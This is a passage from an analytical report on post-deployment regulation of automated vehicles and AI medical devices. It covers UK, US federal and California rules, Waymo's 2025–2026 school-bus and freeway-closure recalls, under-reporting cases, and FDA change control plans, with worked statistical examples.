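Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 followed a joint review by the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, which recommended regulating cars after deployment as well as before. Under the Act, ministers must issue a statement of safety principles intended to make authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to improve road safety in Great Britain. A company is responsible for how each authorised car drives, and ministers can change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

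Ministers must also monitor how authorised cars perform in general and assess whether that performance is consistent with the safety principles. This duty matters for the outer feedback loop because it applies the same standard before and after deployment. To do this work, an in-use regulator needs a list of *notifiable events*, which companies must report. If the list includes breaches of traffic law as well as collisions, the regulator can learn from a car that drives under a red X without hitting anything.

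To tell one maker's problem from a defect in the rules, as in the British proposal that Burton and McDermid took up, somebody has to pool the makers' data. Suppose four makers drive similar distances and the regulator expects five serious events a year from each:

| | Maker A | Maker B | Maker C | Maker D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Year 1 | 14 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 29 |
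| Year 2 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 32 |

Maker A stands out in year 1. If its true average were five events a year, the Poisson distribution gives a chance of about one in 1,400 of 14 or more. In year 2, no maker stands out, since one with an average of five would have nine or more events about one year in fifteen. Each company could honestly report that its record was within the normal range. But if all four makers averaged five, the chance of 32 or more events in total would be less than 1%, so the fleet is probably worse than expected, and only someone with all four records can see this.

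Excess crashes across several makers' vehicles may have a cause other than the rules. The makers may have bought the same defective sensor, or the winter may have been unusually icy. The regulator would have to find out what the crashes have in common before amending the rules.

Britain has not yet been able to try this because much of the Act, which Parliament passed in May 2024, depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, with pilots of taxi- and bus-like services from spring 2026. On that timetable, the complete in-use regime is still at least seven months away.

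### Crash reports and recalls in the United States

American manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, so no federal authority approves a driverless car before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) mainly acts afterwards. If a manufacturer decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it must tell NHTSA within five working days. It must also repair the vehicles free of charge, which for software may mean an over-the-air update. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall. A recall changes one manufacturer's product without changing the federal standards. Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026 followed this procedure.

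To find defects, NHTSA has required crash reports since 2021 under an instrument called the Standing General Order. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) sets out the current version. It applies to 106 named companies and covers crashes in which the system was active at the time or within the preceding 30 seconds:

| What happened | Automated driving system | Driver assistance that steers and controls speed |
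|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the crash involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle had to be towed away | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Less serious property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, or if the car was the only vehicle involved or struck something | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |

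The company must report as soon as it hears an allegation from any source, including a newspaper or a lawsuit, without waiting to confirm the facts. NHTSA expects about 9,600 reports a year and publishes most of their contents every month.

The order, which NHTSA calls an early-warning mechanism, does give earlier warning than lawsuits or national statistics, but it collects almost only lagging indicators. In 2026 NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses, saying they would add to companies' work. The order also leaves out many light collisions in which another vehicle hits the automated car. Suppose a software update makes robotaxis brake for shadows, and the drivers behind keep bumping into them at low speed. If each repair costs $800 and nobody is hurt, the order doesn't require the company to report any of these crashes, although together they would reveal the fault.

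The most important omission is mileage. If two companies each report 40 crashes, one after driving 10 million km and the other after 100 million, the first has ten times the crash rate, but this can't be seen from the reports alone. They are therefore not enough for the comparison between makers that the British proposal requires. NHTSA says it leaves mileage out because the order exists to find individual defects, not to produce "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and because collecting mileage would increase the burden. The agency can ask for mileage once it has opened an investigation.

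NHTSA's own figures make the second reason look weak. It estimates that companies together spend 19,208 hours a year complying with the order, an average of about 175 hours each. If the 67 companies with automated driving systems each spent two hours a month reporting their mileage, the total would rise by about 8%. A fair comparison ultimately needs mileage broken down by road type and weather, which would take more time to report. But even a single monthly total would let NHTSA notice if a crash rate doubled.

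NHTSA has revised the order in light of experience, with amendments in August 2021, April 2023 and April 2025. The 2025 amendment dropped many reports of minor damage, because NHTSA had learned from thousands of earlier reports that these rarely led to an investigation. It also ended duplicate reports on the same crash and the duty to file a report in months without a crash. NHTSA now plans to make the order a permanent regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a paper NHTSA gave the UN working group, the agency is also consulting until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may cover safety cases, safety management systems and monitoring after deployment.

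### California's rules and the lawsuit

States decide who may operate driverless cars on their roads. California does so through permits, and its new rules draw on several years of operation. In 2023, San Francisco's firefighters complained repeatedly that robotaxis were blocking their vehicles. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) responded with draft rules that required companies to help emergency services, for example by answering their calls quickly and moving cars out of an area on request. The drafts also gave the DMV more ways to restrict a company, such as limiting its fleet size, its area or the weather in which it may drive. The DMV could then respond to a moderate problem with something between a warning and a full suspension.

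The drafts asked companies to report more than crashes, including hard braking and cars that get stuck in traffic. Since July 2026, a separate state law has allowed police officers to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Before that, officers had nobody to ticket. The notices are useful data because they do not depend on a company's willingness to report itself.

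The rules took about a year from proposal to approval, which is fast compared with the six to ten years that Rasmussen reported for detailed federal rules. The process included public comment and a revised draft in December 2025. A lawsuit over how the state made the rules shows that a fast process can still be challenged. Public participation takes time, but firefighters, disabled passengers and lorry drivers know things about driverless vehicles that neither the DMV nor the companies can observe. A regulator that cuts consultation short may also lose in court and have to repeat part of the process, which could take longer than the time it saved. The quickest safe course is probably to restrict individual permits immediately and consult fully on the permanent rule.

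NHTSA says its policy is to replace "an onerous patchwork" of state laws with consistent federal requirements. Companies would then have to fill in only one kind of report. But California's demand for data on hard braking could show whether such data are worth having, and no state could run that experiment under a single national rule.

### Does any regime revise its own rules from data?

To monitor deployed systems and revise its rules reliably, a regulator needs comparable data from every company, a standard to compare the data with, and a duty to respond by a certain date if the data show that the standard is not being met.

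| | Data | Power over one company | Way of changing the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN rules | Reports start once countries apply the rules | Held by the authority that granted approval | Working group, with draft amendments due by January 2029 |
| Britain | Full regime planned for the second half of 2027 | Change, suspend or withdraw authorisation | Monitoring against safety principles that ministers can revise |
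| US federal government | Crash reports since 2021, without mileage | Investigation and recall | Ordinary rulemaking; crash-reporting order amended three times |
| California | Crash and other operating reports, police notices | Restrict or suspend permits | Ordinary rulemaking, most recently about a year |

None of them yet has all three. NHTSA has come closest in practice to using observed data to revise its rules, but it used the reports only to decide which reports to collect. Nothing obliges it to change a safety standard if crash rates rise. California changed its substantive rules after bad experiences, through a process that officials had to decide to start. Britain has the best design on paper, because the law connects performance in use with the principles for authorisation, but it has no results so far. The UN working group has a deadline but no fixed link to data, so it could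 meet the deadline with amendments that aren't based on the reports.

Rules lack something like the safety performance indicators used for cars. For instance, a law could require the regulator to respond if the pooled rate of serious events stays above the expected level for two quarters. The regulator would then have 90 days to either propose an amendment or publish its reasons for not doing so. It needs the second option because the counts are small and some alarms will be false. That option corresponds to the written rebuttal that Hawkins and Ryan Conmy ask of companies. Such a law would also help with a difficulty that Burton and McDermid left open, since a regulator that records the expected effect of each amendment can later check whether it occurred.

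### When companies report too little

All these arrangements depend heavily on what companies report about themselves. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 6 metres. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The DMV accused the company of withholding video of the dragging, which Cruise denied. Regulators needed to know about the dragging because it came from a flaw in the software's response to a collision, whereas the first impact was hard to avoid. Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month. In 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for its incomplete reports.

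Under-reporting can also be accidental. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because the company had submitted some crash reports months late, which Tesla blamed on a fault in its data collection. A report that arrives four months late is of little use to a regulator looking for a sudden change after a software update.

Several people who commented on NHTSA's order in 2026 wanted independent or additional verification of the reports. NHTSA refused, arguing that verification would delay the reports and burden the companies, and that it already compares the reports with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints. Delay is a good reason not to check every report before it is filed, but checking a sample afterwards would not delay filing.

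Comparing two independent lists of crashes gives an estimate of how many are missing from both. Suppose a company reports 80 crashes, the police have records of 50 involving its cars, and 40 appear on both lists. The company has reported 40 of the 50 police-recorded crashes, or 80%. If it reports other crashes at the same rate, its 80 reports imply a total of about 100. The two lists contain 90 different crashes, so about 10 are on neither. Serious crashes are usually more likely to appear on both lists, which makes the estimate too low, so analysts should treat minor and serious crashes separately.

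Penalties can encourage honest reporting. The British Act makes it a crime for a company to give false safety information or withhold it, and requires a named person to be responsible for the information. Penalties work best when somebody outside the company could discover the omission. A $1.5 million fine is small for a company that was spending hundreds of millions of dollars a quarter, but losing its permits stopped its driverless service.

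If regulators respond harshly to every report, companies could learn to define events narrowly. Regulators can reduce this risk by judging the event separately from the report. When a company promptly reports and explains a near miss, they should ask about the software but not penalize the company for reporting it. They should stop giving a company the benefit of the doubt on the rest of its safety case if it leaves out what its car did after an impact.

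## What do Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026 show?

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is close to a real test of the three feedback loops. It owns the cars it recalls, so it can monitor all of them and replace their software within days. For each recall, it must file a dated account of what went wrong, which NHTSA publishes.

Waymo issued at least six recalls between May 2025 and November 2026. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covered 1,212 cars and concerned software that a release dated November 2024 had already replaced. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerned cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a high-speed road. Of the other four, two concerned closed freeway lanes, one concerned stopped school buses and one concerned police officers directing traffic. The school bus and closed-lane recalls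 are the most informative about the loops, because in both cases cars kept making the mistake after Waymo released an update meant to prevent it.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces violations of this rule by the company's cars to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove past the stop arm. No component had failed, and the feature had not caused this problem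 with the old prediction method. The danger arose only when the feature was combined with the new method.

On 22 September a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it with its stop arm still out. Waymo's monitoring detected this, but engineers only later recognised it as the first known case. That same month, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. It noted that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and judged that other such incidents had very likely occurred. Waymo later counted 12 police citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November.

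In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rising number of these events and found the cause. On 30 October, the company's Field Safety Committee decided to release a fix immediately instead of waiting for the next scheduled update. Waymo installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. By then, the cars had driven about 16 million miles since the first known case, at a rate of two million miles a week.

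The Robot Report describes a letter in which the school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 times that Waymo cars had illegally passed school buses, once while a student was still in the road. Five of these came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem, though some of those may have involved cars still waiting for the update. The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads when children were being picked up and dropped off. In an email to the company, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), NHTSA asked whether it would do so. Waymo refused, and according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*, it did not explain why.

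Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, and the company filed it eight days later for 3,067 cars, all of which already had the new software. Shepardson (2025) reported in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* that Waymo believed the update had "meaningfully improved performance".

There was some evidence for that belief. Twelve citations in about seven weeks is 1.7 a week. Waymo knew of none for this fault between 17 November and its filing on 10 December, which included a little over two weeks of school, excluding Thanksgiving. At the old rate, the Poisson distribution gives only about a 2% chance of such a gap. But an update that removed four fifths of the violations would have produced the same gap about half the time. Waymo therefore had reason to think that violations had become less frequent, but much less reason to think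 that they had stopped.

The problem persisted into 2026. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports 20 violations in Austin as of early January. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, is examining further incidents there on 12 and 14 January 2026. At least one violation had a different cause. According to Wilson's *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026), a remote operator in Michigan misidentified a school bus. No change to how a car ranks its priorities would prevent that error. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026.

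On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query* covering 2,895 Waymo cars. A recall query is a formal check on whether a recall solved the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix.

More incidents may have come after the fix simply because the period after it was longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, while nearly 51 weeks passed between the end of the fix's installation and NHTSA's query. If NHTSA's count covers all of that time and the fleet drove the same distance each week, the weekly rate rose only if more than about 85% of the incidents came after the fix. If 60% did, the rate fell by nearly three quarters. But the count may mostly cover a shorter time. NHTSA had asked Waymo to answer its questions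 by 20 January 2026, and if most of the incidents come from those answers, the periods before and after the fix are about equally long. A majority afterwards would then mean that the fix had not helped at all. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency has withheld the total.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began taking driverless cars onto freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned roadworks on 11 April 2026, and five more did the same on 19 April. The company's Field Safety Committee began meeting the next day and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how the cars detect and respond to closures. The restriction applied to Phoenix, according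 to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026).

A month later, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes closed for ongoing construction. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second cause resembles the school-bus fault, in which a sensible goal also overrode a more important one.

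This time the committee restricted freeway driving within a day, and on 8 June the Safety Board decided to recall the 3,871 cars capable of driverless freeway trips. The update was meant to help cars recognise construction zones, give those zones a higher priority than other hazards, and slow down if they might already be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a closure. It began installing the software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and finished the installation on 29 June. The filing lists the changes but contains no test results.

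The entries resumed in the autumn, with eight between 1 October and 6 November, according to the November recall notice cited in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three of the eight probably happened at the same roadworks on one night, since *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three cars entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another car tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that it briefly drove onto the shoulder.

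Also on 6 November, Waymo released software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". On 9 November three more cars entered lanes that workers had coned off.

On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling their freeway driving an "imminent hazard". It cited the cars' repeated entries into places where people were working, including those of 18 May. The restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. By 17 November Waymo had also paused freeway trips in its other markets.

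Two days later Waymo filed two recalls. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on a remedy for the first, which concerned closed freeway lanes. The second followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions at a junction, but something then briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished the update for the second recall on 6 November.

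Press reports disagree about the size of these recalls. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions one report that put them at 3,871 vehicles. Rivers gives 4,488 for each and says they cover the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system. The larger figure is almost certainly right. The June filing, which covered only fifth-generation cars, gives 3,871, so the report that used it in November probably repeated the old number.

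### How long did each step take?

The filings and news reports include enough dates to time most of the steps. The day counts in the table start from the first known event in each sequence, unless noted otherwise.

| | School buses | Freeways, spring | Freeways, autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known event | 22 September 2025 | 11 April 2026 | 1 October 2026 or later |
| Safety committee acts | 38 days | 9 days | No date published |
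| Restriction on driving | None | About 9 days in Phoenix; 1 day after the May entries | At most 41 days, by the DMV |
| Update begins | 44 days | 66 days | At most 36 days |
| Update in every car | 56 days | 79 days | Full remedy unfinished |
| Failure recurs | By 12 January, 56 days after the last car got the update | At least 94 days after the last car got the update | 3 days after the 6 November update |
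| Regulatory step | NHTSA investigation, 25 days | Recall report, 62 days | DMV restriction, at most 41 days |

Waymo noticed problems quickly, though less quickly than it might appear from the table. In April, a problem with one car in Phoenix did not lead to a committee meeting, and the committee met only after problems with five more. In Atlanta, a television station found a violation at about the same time as Waymo's own monitoring did. Waymo also installed software quickly, and once an update was ready, it reached every car in 12 or 13 days.

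Finding out whether an update had worked was the slow step. NHTSA asked in December 2025 whether the school-bus recall was sufficient, and opened its query into this 290 days after the deadline for Waymo's answers. The June filing mentions no outside body in its account of Waymo's return to freeways. Waymo installed the software, judged it good enough and resumed after nine days.

During the pause, Waymo had to rely on simulation and whatever supervised driving it did. News reports of the November filing mention no entries between the return on 25 June and 1 October. If there were none, the June update may have worked for three months until something else changed, such as a later software release or the amount of freeway driving. Or the cars may have met few difficult closures over the summer, so the update was not properly tested.

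The fixes also addressed how the last failure happened more than the underlying hazard. In April the cars missed signs on closed ramps, and Waymo improved their information about planned closures. In May they drove between cones in the neighbouring lane, and Waymo changed how they recognised and ranked construction zones. The hazard in both months was a car moving at speed among people working on a road. If the safety case had claimed that cars stay out of closed lanes however the closure is marked, the April failures would have disproved it. Engineers could then have asked how the cars handled cones before any drove between them in San Francisco.

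The DMV acted very quickly for a regulator, six days after the US 101 entries and two days after the next three. Waymo reacted more slowly in November than in May. After seven cars entered roadworks in May, it restricted freeway driving the next day. After three did so on 5 November, it released an update but kept at least some cars on the freeways, as the entries of 9 November show. The nationwide pause came only after the state's order.

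### A good average and a repeated mistake

Waymo's overall safety record is good, and nothing in the two sequences contradicts it. In December 2025 the company claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). By June 2026 its cars had driven more than 170 million miles, and it claimed a thirteenfold reduction (about 92%) in crashes that cause serious injury or worse. By September it claimed a 95% reduction in serious crashes.

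These are the company's own numbers, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently found a 68% reduction. Its figure is smaller partly because it includes many minor crashes. In June the fleet was still well short of the 275 million miles needed for such a comparison of deaths.

A fleet with this record can still pass school buses illegally again and again, for three reasons.

Most traffic violations don't lead to a crash, so crash statistics don't include them. Suppose human drivers have 20 serious crashes per 100 million miles and robotaxis have 2. Suppose a fault then makes the robotaxis pass 500 stopped school buses over that distance, and one pass in 1,000 injures a child. The expected number of serious crashes rises from 2 to 2.5. The robotaxis would still have 87.5% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but that average would do little to reassure parents whose children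 use those bus stops.

A low overall crash rate can also hide a high rate on freeways. If a fleet drives 5% of its miles on freeways and crashes twice as often as people do there, but one fifth as often everywhere else, its overall rate is still 71% below the human rate. A regulator who looked only at the overall rate would see no reason to restrict freeway driving, even though a restriction would be justified.

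And the cars share their software, so they repeat one another's mistakes, as seven of them did on one day in May.

This evidence does not show that Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers around school buses. Human drivers also pass stopped buses illegally, and Waymo's Safety Board considered how often they do so before deciding on the recall, but the filing does not give the figures. A fair comparison would count violations per stopped bus for human drivers and robotaxis in the same cities.

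### The case that the loops worked

On a favourable reading, these events show continuous assurance working as intended. Waymo's monitoring caught the first known school-bus event, which led to no citation and hurt nobody. Within about a month, engineers found a subtle interaction between two parts of the software. In April and May the company restricted its service before any regulator told it to, and lost trips as a result.

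When Waymo adjusted too slowly in November, the DMV intervened. It withdrew one permission and left the rest in place, so Waymo could keep driving on ordinary streets, where its record is strongest. The state lacked this kind of graded response when it suspended Cruise. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reported no collisions or injuries behind the June recall, and Waymo reported none in the autumn closures.

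Defenders can add that human driving has no comparable way to correct mistakes. If thousands of people misread the same confusing junction, no one can correct them all by the end of the month. Waymo describes its recalls as standard steps in refining its technology, and argues that recall procedures designed for physical repairs don't suit software that improves continuously. The school-bus recall partly supports this argument, since it required a repair that every car had already received. But the recall also produced the public chronology. Without it, outsiders would have only a television clip, a letter from a school district and Waymo's assurances, and could not have worked out how long it took to find and fix the problem.

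### The case that they failed

The unfavourable reading is based on both problems coming back after Waymo had closed them. A feedback loop has to measure the effect of its corrections, and there is little public evidence that Waymo did this adequately. Waymo told Austin's schools that the problem was solved, and the district then recorded five more violations. The company returned to freeways nine days after it began installing the June update. Three more entries occurred within three days of the 6 November update.

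People outside the company also noticed many of the problems. NHTSA opened its first investigation because of a media report, and the school district supplied its own count of violations. Video of the Highway 280 incident had spread widely before the DMV's restriction became public. These sources worked because a school bus or a passer-by happened to have a camera, so they would miss a violation on an empty road at night.

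Critics can also point out that Waymo declined to keep its cars away from Austin's school buses for a few hours a day until it had evidence that the fix worked, although it accepted similar restrictions on freeways in the spring. The school-bus fault put children at risk, and Waymo could have kept its cars away at pick-up time without new software.

The absence of injuries is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The filings and reports based on them record 24 entries into closed lanes, 13 in spring and 11 in autumn, without a collision. Even if each entry had an independent 12% risk of a collision, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in 24 entries. Groups of cars also drove into the same roadworks, so the entries were not independent and the uncertainty is greater than this calculation suggests.

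I find that the two readings mostly describe different steps.

Waymo detected problems and restricted its service quickly by any ordinary standard, which supports the favourable reading. But the unfavourable reading is right about how the company confirmed its fixes, at least on the freeways, where it resumed service before it could have had much evidence from the road. The school bus case is less clear, because the original fault may be gone and other faults may be causing the same violation.

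### What would settle it

The most important missing numbers are the denominators needed to calculate failure rates. Nobody outside Waymo and the regulators knows how many stopped school buses the cars meet, or how many freeway closures they handle correctly.

Waymo could probably produce good evidence quickly for school buses. Suppose the faulty software passed one stopped bus in 1,000, and the company wants to show with 95% confidence that the new rate is below one in 10,000. By the reasoning behind the distance formula, it needs about 30,000 encounters without a violation. If 3,000 cars each meet one stopped bus per school day, that takes ten school days.

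Closures are harder to test because they are rarer. If the old software entered one closure in 200 and the target is one in 2,000, Waymo needs about 6,000 closures in which no car enters. A fleet that met 100 separate closures a night would take two months to reach that number, and several cars passing the same cones should count as little more than one test. Waymo can shorten this with supervised drives through real roadworks, but nine days looks too short on almost any assumptions.

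Some of the counts must also come from outside the car, because a car that fails to recognise a closure will not record it. Road authorities know where they have closed lanes, and many school buses carry cameras. Matching those records against the fleet's routes would show what the cars missed.

The public record also does not show whether the three cars of 9 November already had the software released three days earlier. Either the update failed or Waymo left cars on the freeway without it. It is also unclear how many of the later school-bus violations came from the original fault, a remote operator's mistake or something new. NHTSA's query is meant to find the causes of those violations. The DMV can ask for the freeway figures before it lifts its restriction, because Waymo has to demonstrate that its corrections work.

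## Does the approach work for medical devices and general-purpose AI?

Waymo decided for itself when its June update was good enough for the cars to return to freeways. American makers of medical devices can instead agree with their regulator in advance on which updates they may release and which tests each must pass. Burton and McDermid mention medical devices among the systems taking over more decisions from people, and hope others will adapt their ideas to fields beyond driving, but their model covers only AI that performs specific tasks.

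### Updates agreed in advance

A company normally has to apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is slow for software that can improve with each new batch of data. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA proposed an alternative in 2019, the *predetermined change control plan*, and Congress authorised it in 2022. The plan describes future changes and how the company will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without applying again.

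FDA finalised its guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan cover the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely impact. The December 2024 text, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), sets out the process in detail:

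1. *List the changes.* The company describes a small number of specific changes, such as retraining on new data or accepting images from another make of scanner. It states how often it expects to make them, whether people or software will install them, and whether all devices or only those at certain hospitals will receive them.
2. *Fix the tests.* For each change, the company explains how it will collect data, retrain the software, measure its performance and install the update. It sets the pass mark in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data.
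3. *Assess the impact.* The company weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how it will reduce the risks.
4. *Get authorisation.* FDA reviews the plan together with the device.
5. *Make the change.* The company follows the plan, records the results and tells users what has changed. If the new version fails its test, the company does not release it. It may repeat the test only if it finds that the failure had nothing to do with the plan.

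As with repeated road tests, the limit on retesting keeps a bad version from passing by luck. FDA also asks whether the company has a plan to return devices to an earlier version.

FDA illustrates the boundary between permitted changes and new applications with hypothetical devices:

| Device | Change allowed under the plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retrain it to give fewer false alarms while still detecting enough emergencies | Claim that it can predict emergencies before they begin |
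| Skin-lesion software | Run it on more phones whose cameras meet a set standard | Use a thermal camera, or let patients use the software themselves |
| Ventilator software | Retrain it for patients with a particular condition | Make the same change but judge it against a different reference standard |

If a company departs from its plan, FDA generally considers the device adulterated and misbranded, which makes it illegal to sell.

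### A worked example: misplaced feeding tubes

Another of FDA's hypothetical devices checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. Its plan lets the company retrain the software to find more misplaced tubes and make it work with more X-ray machines.

Suppose the original software finds 80% of misplaced tubes, and the plan requires a new version to find at least 88% in a test, with a 95% confidence interval entirely above 80%. If the retrained software finds 44 of 50 misplaced tubes, it reaches 88%, but the interval runs from about 76% to 94%, so it fails. If it finds 352 of 400, the interval runs from about 84% to 91%, so it passes. Collecting 400 such cases takes about 20,000 X-rays if 2% of them show a misplaced tube. The plan should also limit false alarms, because software that flagged every X-ray would find every misplaced tube.

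Suppose the engineers use the same images to teach the software to spot collapsed lungs, and it does this just as well. The company still has to apply again, because the plan does not mention collapsed lungs.

This device is unusually easy to monitor. It changes only the order in which the radiologist reads the X-rays, so the hospital can compare the software's result with the radiologist's on every image.

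### A real update

Fibresolve, made by the American company Imvaria, helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The first version used only CT scans. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026), Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, some of whom work for Imvaria, describe an update made under the device's change plan. The second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If the lung measurement is missing, the device uses the first version.

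The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Patients without the disease whom it correctly ruled out | 86.6% | 88.0% |

The plan required the researchers to show that the new version was less than 10 percentage points worse on each measure, and the new version passed easily. It is less certain that the new version is better. The published percentages imply that the two versions disagreed on ten patients and that the new version was right about eight of them. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time.

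A margin of 10 percentage points is wide for software that identifies only 41% of cases. If each update lowered that rate by 4 points and the company compared it only with the previous version, three updates could each pass and together lower the rate by 12 points. FDA therefore recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the previous version.

The patients also came from registries and trials that collected cases between 2005 and 2018, so the results are weak evidence about today's scanners and patients. Monitoring in use will be harder than it is for feeding tubes. In the study, 94.7% of patients had lung tissue taken by surgery, which gave the researchers a good check on the diagnosis. Doctors use Fibresolve before deciding on invasive tests, so if they come to trust it, fewer patients will have surgery and Imvaria will have fewer confirmed diagnoses to check the software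 against.

### How does a plan compare with pre-verified settings?

Diemert and Weber define static assurance as engineers verifying every permitted setting before release. A change plan is looser, because FDA authorises a type of change and a test for it before the retrained software exists. The plan is closer to dynamic assurance, except that people usually run the test and decide whether to release the software. FDA will also consider plans for automatic updates and suggests that companies set boundaries for them, much like the "safe envelope" that Weyns and colleagues proposed. A ventilator program tuned to one hospital resembles constrained assurance, since the company has shown it to be safe only under that hospital's conditions.

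This is a sensible compromise. Static assurance would rule out most retraining, and a company that set its own test after seeing the results could choose an easy one. A similar plan for robotaxis could have specified how many closed lanes Waymo's updated cars had to handle correctly before they returned to freeways. But a plan can only cover changes that somebody thought of in advance, and Waymo was responding to a failure it had not expected.

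### Few devices have a plan

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) counted how many of the AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had such a plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) gives the figure as 43 of 794 devices, or 5.4%. Only 72% of the 43 had public documents covering all four elements the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the test protocol, the plan for notifying users and the impact assessment.

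*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a higher share for 2024 alone, with plans for 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). If both counts are right, at most 15 plans came from the other two years, so the studies probably differ in how they selected devices or identified plans. Either way, most AI devices have no plan. Dabek and colleagues suspect that unidentified barriers are the reason, although some companies may not intend to change their software much.

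Regulators still expect wider use of change plans. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists guidance on change plans for all medical devices among the documents to be completed that year. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has also finalised principles for agencies that want to adopt such plans, RAPS reports in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

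### Does anyone monitor medical AI after release?

Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues examined 943 such reports from 2010 to 2023 for a set of 823 AI devices. They concluded that the reporting system is inadequate for judging whether these devices are safe and effective.

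Products that identify microbes and products that measure blood glucose account for 63% of the reports. Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98%, but this does not fit their own breakdown, in which the four largest product types make up 82%. The makers of these products may just be better at reporting, so the concentration does not show that the products are worse than others. None of the reports includes the location of the event, and 32% omit the date.

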